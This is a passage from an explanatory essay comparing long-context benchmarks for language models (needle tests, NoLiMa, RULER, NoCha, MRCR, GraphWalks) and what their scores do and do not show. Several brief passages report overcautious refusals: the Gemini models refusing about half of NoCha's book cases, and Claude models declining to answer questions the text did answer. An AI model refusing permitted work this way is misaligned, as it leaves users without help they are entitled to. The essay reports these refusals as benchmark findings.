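The evidence is mixed. In *Context Rot*, Hong and colleagues at Chroma ran several kinds of needle test on 18 models. Chroma makes software for finding relevant passages to give to a model, so it benefits from evidence that models do badly when given everything at once. But it published its code, so others can check the results.

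The researchers used two haystacks, Paul Graham's essays and research papers. They wrote needles to match each and tried both kinds in both haystacks. In the essays, models did better with needles that did not fit, as the objection predicts, but in the research papers the fit made almost no difference. Models also did better when the sentences of each haystack were shuffled, although a planted sentence should stand out less in shuffled text, and the researchers could not explain why. Claude 2.1 had also done better with a sentence taken from the essays themselves than with the out-of-place sentence about a sandwich.

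Sentences that nearly matched the needle had a clearer effect. For a needle about the best writing tip from a college classmate, Hong and colleagues added sentences about a tip from a professor or the classmate's worst tip. One such sentence lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer. Kamradt's haystack had none of these near matches, which are common in real documents.

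### The question repeats the needle's words

Because Kamradt's question nearly repeats his needle, a model can answer it by matching words, without working out what either sentence means.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed nearly all of the overlap in wording between the needle and the question. In one pair, the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The two sentences share no words that would help the model match them, so it has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki to connect them.

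The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 87.5% of these questions correctly on short texts but only 29.8% at 32,000 tokens, less than a sixth of its window. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still answered 64.7% correctly at 128,000 tokens.

Hong and colleagues object that 72.4% of NoLiMa's needle-question pairs require outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge as well as matching. That could explain a low score on short texts, but not the decline in scores as texts get longer, because a model's outside knowledge doesn't depend on the length of the text.

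The problem has persisted in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, fell from 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task, the same model fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. The paper also reports that changing how another small model encodes word positions raised its average on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 46.1%. That model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed but failed to connect it with the needle.

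### One fact is enough

A test with a single needle cannot show whether a model would find every relevant fact in a document. Even with Opus's small miss rate, the chance of missing at least one fact grows when a task depends on ten or fifty of them.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the needle test to cover this and other gaps. In one task, the text contains several "magic numbers" for the same word, such as 12345 in one place and 54321 in another, and the model has to return all of them. In another, the model has to answer several questions at once. Yi-34B, an open model with the same 200,000-token window as Claude 3, lost about 15 points when the number of questions rose from one to eight. When asked for several numbers for one word, it often repeated some and left out others.

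### Nothing has to be combined

RULER also has tasks that require more than finding information. In variable tracking, the text contains scattered statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345. Hsieh and colleagues meant this as a simple stand-in for keeping track of a person whom a text refers to in different ways. In a word-counting task, the model has to name the ten most common words in a long list. This stands in for summarizing, where the relevant material is spread over the whole text.

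The researchers ran 13 tasks on 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the plain needle test, but their scores on the full set of tasks fell as the text got longer. GPT-4 fell from 96.6% at the shortest length to 81.2% at the longest, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 96.5% to 66.6%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro barely declined, from 96.7% to 94.4%.

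Hsieh and colleagues set a pass mark of 85.6%, the score of a small, older model at 4,000 tokens. Each of the 17 models had an advertised context window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed at that length, and only Gemini passed at 128,000. Yi-34B did not pass at any length above 32,000.

RULER did not include Claude 3, so it gives no direct evidence about Opus. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on a needle test and still show large drops in performance on other tasks. The researchers acknowledged they had not shown that variable tracking or word counting predicts performance on real documents, and they advised against preferring RULER to more realistic tests such as NoCha.

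### Claims about whole novels

NoCha, short for "a novel challenge", is the most useful of these tests for judging the March 2024 claims, because Karpinska and colleagues ran it on Claude 3 Opus. They asked people who had recently read a novel to write pairs of claims about it. Each pair had one true and one false claim about the same event or character, differing in only one point. They collected 1,001 pairs about 67 books, 63 of which came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned their plots in training. The books averaged 127,000 tokens and ranged from 49,000 to 336,000.

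The model received a whole book and one claim at a time, explained its reasoning and answered true or false. The claims came in pairs, and pair accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the model answered correctly on both claims. Random guessing would score 25%.

An example from NoCha's website shows why the pairing matters. The true claim is that a character in *The Tainted Cup* cannot work out which portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" is actually a cure for a poison. One model rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key had not come from a particular chest. It also rejected the false claim, which mentions the same chest, but without raising that objection. It got one of the two answers right without understanding the story.

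The commercial models scored as follows in mid-2024:

| Model | Pair accuracy | True claims judged correctly | False claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |

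Opus judged 463 of 937 pairs correctly, on the books that fit its window. All the open models scored below 25%.

In 450 pairs, or 48%, Opus judged both claims true or both false, although exactly one was true. It got both claims wrong in only 24 pairs. Its errors therefore came mostly from failing to tell which of two similar claims the book supported, and seldom from believing the opposite of what happened.

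To estimate human accuracy, Karpinska and colleagues had other readers of six of the books check 152 single claims. The readers agreed with the original label on 148, or 97.4%. Opus's comparable score, its average accuracy on single claims, is 73.4%, so its error rate was about ten times the readers' rate.

For a sample of 121 pairs, annotators also noted how much of the book a reader would need. Of these pairs, 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. The commercial models together scored 41.6% on those, 47.6% on pairs that depended on one longer passage, and 59.8% on pairs that depended on a sentence or two. This pattern supports the objection that combining information is harder than finding it, but the last figure comes from only 15 pairs and could easily be off by ten points or more.

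Even so, 59.8% is far below a typical needle score. GPT-4 Turbo found 100% of needles at 128,000 tokens in RULER's plain version of the test. A sentence in a novel is harder to use than a planted one, perhaps because it fits its surroundings and is worded differently from the claim.

Even when Opus judged a claim correctly, its explanation sometimes contained errors. Three of the researchers checked explanations for claims about books they had read and found errors in 13 of the 77 that Opus gave for correct verdicts. This was the lowest error rate of the five models they checked.

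### Scores near 100% no longer rank models

In June 2024, Anthropic ran its needle test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 99.7% of needles both on average and at 200,000 tokens. Opus had found 99.4% on average and 98.3% at 200,000 tokens. The newer model was slightly better on this test but clearly worse on NoCha, where it scored 41.0% against Opus's 49.4% on the same number of pairs.

Part of that gap comes from how strictly the two models judged claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both claims in 398 pairs, while Opus accepted both in 307. In one case Sonnet rejected a true claim about a benevolent ghost because the book never explicitly called her benevolent, although her actions made it plain. Sonnet averaged 69.4% on single claims, only four points below Opus. NoCha therefore does not prove that Sonnet read less well, but it does show that a buyer cannot tell from a gain of a fraction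 of a point on a needle test which model will better answer questions about a long book.

### The case for needle tests

These objections concern what a high score means, but a low score is still informative because a model that cannot find a plainly worded sentence will not reliably combine several subtler ones. In 2023 the test revealed weaknesses in GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 that users would have run into in practice, even if some of Claude 2.1's misses were refusals to answer.

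The test also lets the tester set the context's length and the needle's depth exactly. NoCha can't show whether a model does worse with evidence from the middle of a book, because the evidence is often scattered throughout the book. RULER reports one score per length, with no breakdown by depth.

Needle tests are also cheaper to create, because a short program can produce thousands of prompts at any length and another can grade the answers. Karpinska and colleagues spent $3,330 on writing and checking their claims and about $8,000 on running the commercial models. They keep most of the data private, partly for copyright reasons and partly to keep it out of training sets, so outsiders cannot rerun the full test. The two Gemini models refused to process about 48% of the cases.

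Needle tests are a reasonable first check, but a pass is not evidence that a model can do anything more demanding. Anthropic used its version roughly as a first check in June 2024, when it wrote that it ran the test "to confirm its retrieval abilities".

### Separating length from difficulty

A low NoCha score could mean that a model handles long texts poorly, or that it does this kind of reasoning poorly at any length. The results by genre suggest that the difficulty of the reasoning matters. The commercial models scored 56.4% on historical novels, 46.8% on contemporary ones and 38.8% on speculative fiction, where the reader has to learn the rules of an invented world. The historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones, so length cannot explain why the models scored higher on them.

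To separate the two causes, a tester has to ask the same question with and without the surrounding text. Karpinska and colleagues did this with four collections of short stories. They gave each model a claim about one story, along with either that story alone (a prompt of about 21,000 tokens) or the whole collection (about 129,000 tokens).

Opus's pair accuracy was up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection than with only the relevant story. The other Claude and GPT models tested lost less, but still a substantial amount, and the Gemini models were fairly robust. This is the strongest evidence that Opus's near-perfect recall did not carry over to harder questions, because the claims and the relevant story stayed the same and only the amount of other text changed. But 44.5 points is the largest drop, and four collections are a small sample. The models also made mistakes when they had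 only the relevant story, so the difficulty of the task explains some of the low scores.

Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison a year later. They tested models on 306 questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens each, using both the full history and a version cut to the roughly 300 relevant tokens. All the models did significantly better with the short version, including those that reasoned before answering. Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat did not give the dates, although it did. Claude 2.1 had also declined to answer on Kamradt's test.

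Fiction.liveBench applies the idea across a range of lengths. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, it has 36 questions about 30 stories, each shortened to several lengths while keeping the details that matter.

Researchers have not settled whether models fail at finding evidence in long texts or at using it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) concludes that extra length hurts performance even when the model has found everything it needs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes failures to the search for evidence. Its test places NoLiMa's needles in texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle as well as answer, which helps distinguish answers based on the text from guesses. Each conclusion may be right for different tasks.

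### Long-context tests in 2026

The 2024 scores are now history. Developers have moved to harder synthetic tests and much longer texts, and their models have improved quickly.

One common test is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The prompt is a long conversation in which a user makes several similar requests, and the model has to return the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The eight-needle version has eight candidates, so the model has to keep track of their order as well as match words. The two tasks in GraphWalks, the network-tracing test, are searching outward step by step from a starting point and naming a given point's parents, which are the points that link directly to it.

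AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives the MRCR scores that Anthropic published in spring 2026 for its own and rival models. Willison reports those of OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, and Agentpedia the GraphWalks scores of two Anthropic models:

| Test | Model | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 million | 25.9% |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-5.4 | 1 million | 36.6% |
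| MRCR, eight needles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 78.3% |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 256,000–512,000 | 100% |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 512,000–1 million | 96.3% |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 256,000 | 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Mythos 5 | 256,000 | 91.1 |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 million | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Mythos 5 | 1 million | 79.4 |
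| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Mythos 5 | 1 million | 97.5 |

GraphWalks scores range from 0 to 100 and drop for both missing and wrong answers. Astra's MRCR scores cover ranges of length, so they are not exactly comparable with the other scores at a million tokens. Still, OpenAI's models clearly improved within a year, from failing most eight-needle questions at the longest lengths to answering nearly all of them, in texts much longer than Claude 3's 200,000 tokens.

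Astra scores 100% on the eight-needle test with texts of up to 512,000 tokens, so that test is reaching the same ceiling that Kamradt's test reached in 2024. Models can still improve on the GraphWalks search at a million tokens. But as Hong and colleagues point out, a longer prompt in that test also contains a larger network to search. Mythos 5's lower score at a million tokens may therefore come from the harder problem, the longer text or both.

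Developers have also begun to use methods that don't rely on a single long prompt. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when a context window fills up and search earlier windows for details that the notes left out. Anthropic says its Fable 5 model stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work. Success in such work depends partly on what the model writes down and whether it later searches in the right place. MRCR and GraphWalks don't measure either skill when the whole text is in one prompt.
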